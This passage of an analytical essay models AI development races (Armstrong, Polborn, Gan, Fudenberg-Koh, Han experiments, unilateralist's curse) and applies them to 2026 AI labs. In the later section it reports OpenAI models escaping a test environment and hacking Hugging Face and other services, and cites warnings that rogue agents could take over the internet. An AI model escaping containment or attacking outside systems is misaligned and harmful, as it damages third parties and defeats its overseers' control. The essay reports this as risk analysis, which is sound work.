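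|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 36% | 99% |
| 200 | 2% | 16% |

With a 50-year race, nearly two-thirds of bold firms fail, yet at least one of the ten almost always survives to take the market. If a common cause would ruin all ten at once, the last column would match the middle one, and cautious firms would have a much better chance. But they benefit only if they survive the disaster themselves, as careful banks must when a financial crisis bankrupts bold ones.

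If bold firms have already replaced all the cautious ones, a disaster that ruins the last bold firm leaves an empty market, and newcomers may be just as bold. Caution can recover only if some cautious firms remain or others learn from the disaster.

Delayed losses also affect imitation, because a manager who judges a bold firm by its past ten years has an 82% chance of seeing only gains from boldness. In the fifty-state simulation, states suffered the losses from each war as they fought it, so caution did better than it would have if losses had been rarer and larger.

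### Coalitions against aggressors

Other competitors can also shorten the delay by punishing aggression themselves. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how mobile hunter-gatherers prevent any one man from dominating the band. They ridicule, reprimand and ostracize a would-be despot, and may kill him if that fails. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because a coalition of ordinary members controls the individuals who would otherwise control them.

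In the contest model, such a punishment acts as a hazard that falls only on the aggressor. If survival is worth 100 prizes and fights are otherwise harmless, about a 0.65% chance of execution for each doubtful claim would remove the advantage of overconfidence. The network simulations of bluffing made punishment automatic, but real punishers need a reason to act. Suppose a bully takes 1 unit from each of ten others, and anyone who challenges him openly loses 5 units on average. Nobody will challenge him alone. But if all ten can plan an ambush in which each loses 0.2 units, they all gain by it.

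The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that such killings changed human nature. He distinguishes reactive aggression, which is an impulsive response to a challenge, from proactive aggression, which is planned. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) compares nine explanations for why humans show so little reactive aggression. Most of them, such as women's preference for gentle men or the choice of cooperative hunting partners, do not explain what stopped a powerful man from taking food and mates by force. Lethal weapons could have stopped him, but earlier human species had them too.

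Wrangham favours language as the explanation, because people who can talk can find out whether others share their grievance, agree on a victim and choose a moment when he cannot fight back. He dates the change to shortly before 300,000 years ago, because early *Homo sapiens* fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 315,000 years old, have shorter faces and smaller teeth and brow ridges than their ancestors had. Domesticated animals show similar changes, and breeding silver foxes only for tameness has produced several of them.

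Coalitions alone are not enough to stop aggressive males from winning, as chimpanzees show. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) reviews 13 severe attacks by gangs of chimpanzees on males of their own group. By Wrangham's count, the alpha male was an attacker six times and a victim three times, and the male who led a gang usually kept or gained the top rank. The gangs therefore helped bullies. The attacks seem to have begun spontaneously, and attackers were injured in three of them. Hunter-gatherers, by contrast, use planned executions against bullies. The band often chooses an executioner in advance, typically a relative of the victim so that the killing doesn't start a feud.

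Nobody can quantify how often early humans carried out such executions, as Wrangham himself acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) cites records of the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay. Of 87 deaths among males aged 15 to 54 while the Ache lived in the forest, only one was a killing by a member of the same band, and the victim was a teenager.

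Such a low rate could still be enough over a long period. Suppose that in every generation a group executes one man in 87, always the most aggressive, before he has children, and that 30% of the variation in aggressiveness is heritable. By the standard formula for selection on a heritable trait, average aggressiveness would fall by one standard deviation in about 220 generations. Wrangham estimates that the process has lasted at least 12,000 generations, so executions could have been one-fiftieth as effective and still produced that change. This calculation is not evidence that executions actually had such an effect.

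Kimbrough and colleagues raise two further objections. Violent men could have formed coalitions of their own, such as a few brothers who protected each other and terrorised the rest. Language may also have come too late, since some linguists think people could say little more than two-word phrases until about 200,000 years ago. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest instead that elders killed the infants of violent men, which would have been safer and needed fewer words. They acknowledge that the evidence is largely circumstantial.

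Other doubts concern whether human aggression declined as the hypothesis requires. According to Kimbrough and colleagues, Sánchez-Villagra and van Schaik consider the fox experiments misleading because breeders selected the animals deliberately. Wrangham concedes that a comparison of skull injuries found similar rates, about 5%, in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. He also accepts that no formal model has established when subordinates gain by killing an alpha male, who may be useful to the group.

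The evidence that coalitions punish bullies in living hunter-gatherer societies is much stronger than the evidence that executions reshaped the species. Even if Wrangham is right that they did, the executions selected for only a limited kind of caution. His hypothesis explains how people could become less impulsive while remaining capable of planned violence, which the executioners themselves used. It concerns aggression and does not show that people came to judge their own strength more accurately.

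### Conditions and their effects

The conditions interact, so the table gives the effect of each when the others stay the same.

| Condition | Model or evidence | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict may destroy a competitor that has much to lose | Johnson-Fowler model with c = pV | Towards caution |
| Competitors have little future to lose | Enquist and Leimar's model of fatal fighting | Towards aggression, even to the death |
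| Every claim carries a hazard for the claimant | Johnson-Fowler model with a hazard added | Towards caution, with about twice the weight of an equal danger from conflict |
| A loss falls on all competitors alike | Replicator equation | None, so any existing advantage of boldness remains |
| Competitors copy a rival who did better than they did | Bilancini and colleagues | Towards aggression, however costly fights between aggressors are |
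| Leaders gain more or suffer less than followers | Hunt and colleagues | Towards aggression, unless followers have enough influence |
| Disaster usually strikes before the bold have a lasting lead | Survival calculation for bold firms | Towards caution, but less so when many bold competitors face independent risks |
| Coalitions can punish aggressors cheaply | Boehm's accounts of hunter-gatherers; Wrangham's hypothesis | Against impulsive aggression, though planned aggression can persist |

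## Models and an experiment on AI races

Building a dangerous technology puts a developer at risk even if no rival is building it, and much of the harm would fall on other people. In most formal models of AI races, developers neglect safety anyway, even though they correctly judge both their own strength and the danger.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model of this kind. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

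A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do so under three conditions:

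- **No information.** No team knows any capability, not even its own. All choose s = μ/(en).
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- **Public information.** Everyone knows every capability. The most capable team wins with s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

If a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

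The first formula balances two effects of a small cut in safety, δ. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers the team's expected payoff by δ/n. The two effects are equal when s = μ/(en).

With public information, the second team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is more than the lead, Δ, below the leader's safety level, s. It would then get at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if the leader's safety level is above Δ/e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.3 without making overtaking worthwhile. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%.

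The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about their relative capabilities. A team that doesn't know its position must choose one safety level for close and lopsided races alike, and a small cut in safety rarely changes who wins. Teams that can see each other's capabilities know when the race is close, and the leader of a close race has to give up most of its precautions. A large lead allows more safety, but never more than complete safety, so the safety gained in lopsided races does not make up for what is lost in close ones.

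Private information is usually less dangerous than public information because only teams of low capability take risks. A disaster then requires a weak winner, so all the teams must be weak. In the third row of the table, however, where enmity is low and skill matters little, public information is safer.

Knowledge has a different effect in the Johnson-Fowler contest model, where uncertainty about rivals makes bias more useful. Competitors in that model have fixed strength, so one that knows it is weaker stays out of the contest. An AI team that learns it is slightly behind can instead catch up by dropping precautions, and the leader then has to drop some of its own to stay ahead. Better information can therefore prevent mistaken fights in the contest model but make an AI race more dangerous.

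### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams raise the danger whenever teams have no information or full information. A team's precautions protect it only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more teams. When teams have private information and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the danger. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, the danger falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because a weak team is then unlikely to win.

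Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are usually the worst case. In his model, players choose how loosely to restrict their technology. If the loosest player exceeds an unknown threshold, a catastrophe strikes everyone. Otherwise, a looser player has a better chance of winning a prize.

A player who is more cautious than the least cautious rival gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. All players therefore choose the same level of caution in any pure-strategy equilibrium. Whether that level is stable depends only on the player who values winning most, because that player is the first to want to be less cautious. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium.

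Suppose that the chance of catastrophe equals the looseness of the loosest player, measured from 0 to 1. Player A values winning at a fifth of the harm it would suffer in a catastrophe, and player B at a hundredth. Polborn's parameter α, which measures how strongly an advantage in strength affects who wins, is 5. Under his equilibrium condition, the chance of catastrophe is then at least 18.5%. If both players were like B, it could be as low as 1.2%. One eager player therefore raises the minimum risk about fifteenfold, even though both players know the true risk.

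With five players, of whom at least one is like A, the minimum falls to 14.6%. A small gain in strength changes the odds less against four rivals. In this model, a player who goes further than everyone else also raises the danger whether or not they win. Much of the disagreement with the 2013 model is therefore about the technology, specifically whether an unsafe AI is dangerous only if its developer wins the race.

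### Racing for a prize with negative value

In a later model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), more firms again bring more danger. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or outdo people at many kinds of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

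If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share of those resources on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative. Firms in larger markets race anyway.

A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win, Dziuda explains in an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works.

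For example, suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely and that every firm would lose 30 in a catastrophe. With two careful firms, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and the expected value of building AGI is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. With five hurried firms, the chance is 40% and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so all five would be better off if nobody built it.

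But a firm that withdraws still expects to lose 0.4 × 30 = 12 if the others continue. Staying gives it a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 6 after allowing for the danger, which reduces its expected loss to 10.8. Withdrawing would be better only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than four percentage points.

A penalty that fell only on the firm responsible would change this calculation. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 15 for a firm to expect to lose more through its own catastrophes (0.4 × 15 = 6) than it could expect to gain from success. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, uses a model from finance to show similarly that the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin. Tan also derives the private liability needed to make waiting worthwhile again. Such a penalty could be collected only after a disaster that courts and companies survived.

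In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical market size, but with fewer firms it can make AGI safer, because developers have enough for both speed and safety. If a firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious public project can have a similar effect.

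Polborn's earlier model gives less reason to think that one player's restraint reduces the danger. If the others don't change their behavior, the least careful of them still determines how great the danger is, and the careful player only reduces its own chance of winning.

### How much the contest adds, and when restraint can last

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify these incentives. His model covers the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, chosen to serve the labs' joint interests, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

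The labs do not reach this outcome because each ignores most of the hazard that its speed imposes on the others, and each hopes to arrive first. Gan measures the two effects by removing one at a time. The results depend on which he removes first, but on average the contest for first place explains 65% of the difference in danger when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

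Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. The result is better read as an estimate of how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, not as a measure of how strongly real labs want to win. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest fits the assumed behaviour.

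One lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. But if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead by hurrying. The 2013 model's warning about information concerns knowledge of a rival's position, which leaves the rival's lead intact, while shared findings would remove that lead. Gan notes that real open-source releases come late, leave much out, and also reach foreign rivals.

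Developers in most of these models make one choice and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead change speed at any moment and react to each other. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in AI safety research, rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than a racing firm advances. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

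Suppose two equally advanced firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety advances half as fast as the firms do. If both keep exactly to the threshold, they give up five percentage points of growth. If firms above the threshold face a constant hazard, this restraint is better for both when the hazard exceeds 5% a year.

Whether the firms restrain themselves depends on the level of danger. If it is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint by firms tied at the threshold is not. At intermediate levels, either can be an equilibrium, so firms in the same situation may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. If the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour restraint.

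In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes matters worse. If firms can hide new capabilities before release, a firm that breaks its restraint can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model had no chance to respond, so they could use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Where firms can watch each other and adjust, Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide, and it suggests that openness will help.

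### Unsafe strategies that spread by imitation

Evolutionary models of AI races do not assume that developers calculate their best choice. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modeled developers who imitate more successful ones, and worked out how the outcome depends on the risk of cutting corners. In their model, an unsafe developer advances s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p.

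In the simplest case, the final prize is much larger than anything earned on the way, and winning s times sooner is worth s times as much. Two safe developers can each expect half the prize, and two unsafe ones s(1 − p)/2. An unsafe developer facing a safe one expects s(1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing. With s = 1.5, three regions follow:

| Chance that unsafe development ends in a setback (p) | Result of imitation |
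|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development spreads, and developers earn more than if all were safe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development spreads, although all would earn more if all were safe |
| Above 78% | Safe development spreads |

The upper boundary is where safe and unsafe developers earn the same in a population split evenly between them. The middle region is the most troubling because imitation there leads developers away from the outcome that would be best for them.

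*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) combines a newer evolutionary model with a test on human players. In each round, two players choose between Safe, which moves a player forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moves a player forward by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more immediately. Two Unsafe players get 2 units each, and two Safe players get 1 each. If only one player chooses Unsafe, that player gets 2.4 units and the other gets 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ends, the player who has gone further receives 100 units, and tied players share them.

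The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The chance is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. At a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser runs no such risk. Players who never change their choice can expect these earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
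|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 60%, a player earns more by making the same choice as the opponent: 59 instead of 48.6 if the opponent plays Safe, and 27.2 instead of 5.4 if the opponent plays Unsafe. Distrust is therefore enough to produce a dangerous race, even if both players would prefer a safe one.

The evolutionary model adds two strategies that copy the opponent's previous choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players strongly favour successful strategies, always choosing Unsafe dominates at maximum risks below about 20%. The copying strategy that starts with Unsafe dominates between 20% and 60%. Above 60%, the copying strategy that starts with Safe dominates, and Unsafe choices almost disappear.

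Always choosing Safe never lasts, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, copy Safe from then on, and win every race by half a step at very little risk. The copier that starts with Safe succeeds when the risk is high because, against an Unsafe opponent, it stays half a step behind throughout, collects its earnings from each round, and leaves the opponent to face the setback.

### What people did in the experiment

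Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each pair played the race at one of the three maximum risks. The players did not become steadily more careful as the risk rose:

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

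The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference (−0.03 standard deviations). People's taste for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. At the highest setting, a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a 51% chance of losing everything.

People chose Unsafe more often at 10% than at the higher risks, by about a third of a standard deviation in each comparison. Both differences are barely significant (p = 0.049). The researchers added the 10% setting after seeing the first results, and 69% of the people they recruited for it were South African, compared with 23% for the 60% setting and 43% for the 90% setting. The differences between the risk levels were no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other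 characteristics.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. People who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

This pattern looks like retaliation or self-defence, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. Among players who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 1.9 in the main analysis. In a second analysis, which accounted for each pair's general level of recklessness, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3, and the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

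The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). By contrast, after players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates showed that those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. The researchers describe the result as exploratory because they looked for it only after their original predictions had failed.

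The evolutionary model fits the experiment best when payoffs have little influence on imitation. At that setting, a player copies someone who earns 50 units more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fit is therefore little evidence about whether this kind of selection shaped people's choices. The experiment also cannot show how people treat a danger to others, because each player's recklessness threatened only that player's own earnings. It did not test overconfidence either, because the experimenters did not ask players to estimate their chances of winning.

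### The most optimistic actor decides for all

All the players in this experiment knew the exact risk, but real developers have to estimate it, and they will disagree. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Several developers estimate this chance independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each developer goes ahead if its own estimate is below 5%.

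| Developers able to go ahead | Lowest estimate, on average | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 82% |

No developer in this example is biased. Each would be right on average over many projects, and each applies the same sensible limit. Yet those who go ahead put the risk at 2.4% on average, less than a quarter of its true size. Anyone who studied only them would conclude that developers are wildly optimistic. (The figures are approximate, because a normal distribution allows a few estimates below zero.)

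Developers who read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the lowest of five estimates averages 5.9% and the lowest of ten averages 4.6%. But shared errors also mean that the whole group may be too optimistic at once.

Requiring agreement helps much more. If the five developers went ahead only when at least three of them put the risk below 5%, the chance of going ahead would fall from 58% to 3%. A developer can also protect itself by asking why nobody else has acted. If four competent rivals have looked at the same project and held back, its own estimate of the risk is probably too low. Bostrom and his co-authors argue that people in this position should give weight to the others' judgement.

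A race makes that harder, because silent rivals may be about to go ahead. It could also let the most optimistic developer set the pace, even for developers who know that its estimate of the danger is too low. In Polborn's model, the others match the player who values winning most, since their own caution no longer makes anyone safer. A player who underrates the danger behaves much like one who values winning more, so the others would match it too.

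### What overconfidence would add

None of these models includes overconfidence in the sense of a competitor overrating itself. The developers in the models by Armstrong, Polborn, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh are reckless because of their incentives, as are the firms that race for AGI at a loss. The evolutionary models don't include beliefs. Only the unilateralist's curse involves mistaken beliefs, and these are about how dangerous a project is, not how capable the developer is.

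Adding each kind of error to Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a surprising result. Take two teams with private information, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2. One team has a capability of 1, exactly in the middle of the range, and its rival judges everything correctly. The first team's choice depends on what it believes:

| The team's belief | Safety it chooses | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster, whoever wins |
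|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 50% | 38% |
| Its capability is 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 34% |
| The danger is 20% smaller than it is | 0.38 | 63% | 46% |
| The danger is half as large as it is | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The overconfident team takes more precautions because it thinks it can still win, so it loses more races and makes the outcome slightly safer. Optimism about the danger has the opposite effect. A team that underrates the danger by a fifth wins more often than one that judges it accurately, although its expected payoff is a little lower (0.23 instead of 0.25). If investors or imitators reward whoever wins, and no disaster has yet happened, this optimism will spread while overconfidence declines.

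Overconfidence could still make a race more dangerous by drawing in more competitors. Every team in this model takes part, but in Camerer and Lovallo's market experiment, people who overrated their skill entered contests they would have done better to avoid. In the model, with no information about capabilities and the same enmity and μ, a race between two teams is completely safe, while a race between five has a 60% chance of ending in disaster.

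## Whether AI developers and states meet the conditions

On September 12, 2026, the heads of four rival AI companies called within nine hours of each other for slower development of their technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies should pace their work on the most advanced systems. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that these companies rarely agree on anything.

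These four leaders said they wanted to go slower, yet they had been racing. They fit the contest model less easily than leaders who overrate their chances and press on.

### What developers say about the danger

Four days earlier, researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

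Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several prominent people's estimates of the danger:

| Person | Position | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Over 10% for human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10% to 20% for human extinction caused by AI |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceXAI | As high as 20% |
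| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |

The figures don't all measure the same thing, since Amodei's covers outcomes short of extinction and only Hubinger's has a time limit. They also come from a few famous people, who are not a fair sample of the field. The Next Web points out that many serious researchers give much lower figures, and some put the chance at effectively zero because they don't expect the necessary leap in capability. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues instead that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. This assumes that intelligence brings concern for people, and the two sides disagree largely about whether it does.

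Nobody can tell from past disasters alone whether AI developers and states meet the conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks comes slowly. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to those risks if they wait.

Some people who give high estimates may also gain from them. Critics saw Hubinger's statement as fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Coxon is harder to suspect of this because he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

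If the estimates are sincere, these people show no obvious optimism bias. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction and keeps building has either accepted the risk or feels unable to stop. Coxon says researchers in the companies see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the national security specialist Connor Martin calls this a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

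Amodei's change of position supports this reading. In January he was already warning of civilisation-level damage, as Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reported, but he also called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he wanted to slow down as far as the American lead allowed. His fear may have grown in between, but it was already grave in January, so his expectations about what rivals would do seem to have mattered at least as much.

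### Where overconfidence could still enter

A developer can judge the danger of AI correctly and still misjudge how careful it is compared with its rivals. Many people in AI companies reason that if they stopped, AI development would be left to whoever worries least about the danger. This argument works only for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals.

Suppose an AI race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster if a certain firm stays out. If the firm joins, it will win half the time, but everyone will hurry more, which adds five percentage points to the risk. If the firm's own AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, joining raises the overall risk to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 15 + 5 = 22.5%, so the firm should stay out. But if the firm wrongly believes that its AI has only a 5% chance of causing a disaster, it expects an overall risk of 17.5% and joins, thinking that this makes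 the race safer.

A developer that wrongly believes it is more careful than its rivals is making the error called overplacement, here about carefulness instead of strength. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the more responsible developer, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). It may be right, but other technology leaders resent the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, and they cannot all be more careful than average. A proper test would have each company head estimate the danger from every company, including their own, and then compare the estimates with results. Public statements are a poor substitute, especially from people selling shares, who have a financial reason to present their companies as safe.

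The better evidence of overconfidence concerns developers' control of their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, along with four other services. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before such attacks began. In November, staff at several leading companies complained that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, according to interviews with more than two dozen people in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

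An executive who ignores a warning may have judged correctly that the danger is small, and newspapers rarely report warnings that come to nothing. But a company whose systems escape twice in three months has probably overestimated its ability to contain them. The contest model deals only with a company's belief that it will win the race, not with its belief that it can contain its systems.

### The prize, the losses and the time left

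The prize is large. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

A company can lose no more than it has. A firm worth $2 trillion that accepts an additional 1% chance of ruin loses $20 billion on average. It breaks even if taking that risk also raises its chance of doubling in value by one percentage point. A 1% chance of killing everyone also means 80 million deaths on average, but the firm does not count these among its losses. A gamble that is terrible for humanity can therefore look to the firm as if it has a high benefit-cost ratio, which is the condition that favours boldness in the contest model.

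AI development also fits the contest model less well because competitors in that model lose the resource if they all hold back, whereas AI would still be there to develop next year. Martin describes a fatalistic belief in the industry that if somebody can invent a technology, somebody will. If that is right, a firm that waits may lose its share, but the resource does not disappear. No company has yet taken all of it either, since investors value both Anthropic and OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars. That could change quickly if AI systems began to build better successors without human help, because a small lead might then grow until nobody could close it.

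Much of the damage a careless developer causes would fall on others, as it already has. Hugging Face and the other victims suffered the July attack, while OpenAI lost two weeks of some kinds of training. Extinction would kill careful and careless developers alike, so it would not favor the careful ones.

A developer that expects its rivals to continue also counts only the danger it adds. Under the contest model's hazard condition, given earlier, a firm that could prevent a 10% chance of disaster by staying out should do so if its survival is worth more than about 6.5 times the prize. If staying out would lower the danger by only one percentage point, survival must be worth more than 65 times the prize. Two firms can therefore agree on the size of the danger but disagree about whether staying out would reduce it.

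Time is probably short as well. If Hubinger's 10% risk over a decade were spread evenly, at about 1% a year, a three-year race would end without disaster 97% of the time, and bold developers would usually gain their lead before they had a disaster to learn from. An even spread is unlikely, though, because the danger presumably grows with the power of the systems. Amodei wrote in September that rogue agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months.

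Most of the models leave out the smaller accidents that come before a final disaster. Martin lists the Hugging Face attack first among his reasons why public opinion shifted. Developers who can learn from a near miss have a chance to become cautious in time, unlike the bold firms in the earlier survival calculation.

Developers know each other's strength less well than public tests of their products suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. In the contest model, more uncertainty of this kind strengthens whichever bias the stakes favour. Confidence is easy to see, since company heads constantly announce their plans. But the commitment effect also requires rivals to back down, and in September all four leading companies were still in the race. If displays of confidence help at all, they are more likely to work on investors than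 on rivals.

### Whether cautious companies lose

Investors have given mixed signals. AI stocks fell in the week after the September calls, so investors overall seem to have disliked the prospect of a slowdown. But Anthropic went public after warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same prospectus that described its path to $2 trillion. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

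Investors evidently tolerate talk of danger, which may even advertise the product's power, but restraint that costs money is harder for them to accept. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models, that it had been prepared to keep regardless of what its rivals did. Competitive pressure seems to have contributed, though one decision by one company cannot show how much.

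Testing for selection itself would require comparing what happened to companies that slowed down and companies that did not. OpenAI's training pauses are the obvious cases, but they were short and customers could still use its products, so they provide little evidence of how a long slowdown would affect market share.

Departures could make a company bolder without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 30% of a company's researchers are very worried about the danger, and 20% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of their colleagues. If new recruits resemble the staff who stay, the worried share falls to 19% in five years. Coxon left over safety, and so did Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024. Two departures don't establish a pattern, though, and people also leave for better pay or out of boredom. Worried researchers may also start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did, which adds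 a cautious competitor and makes the race more crowded.

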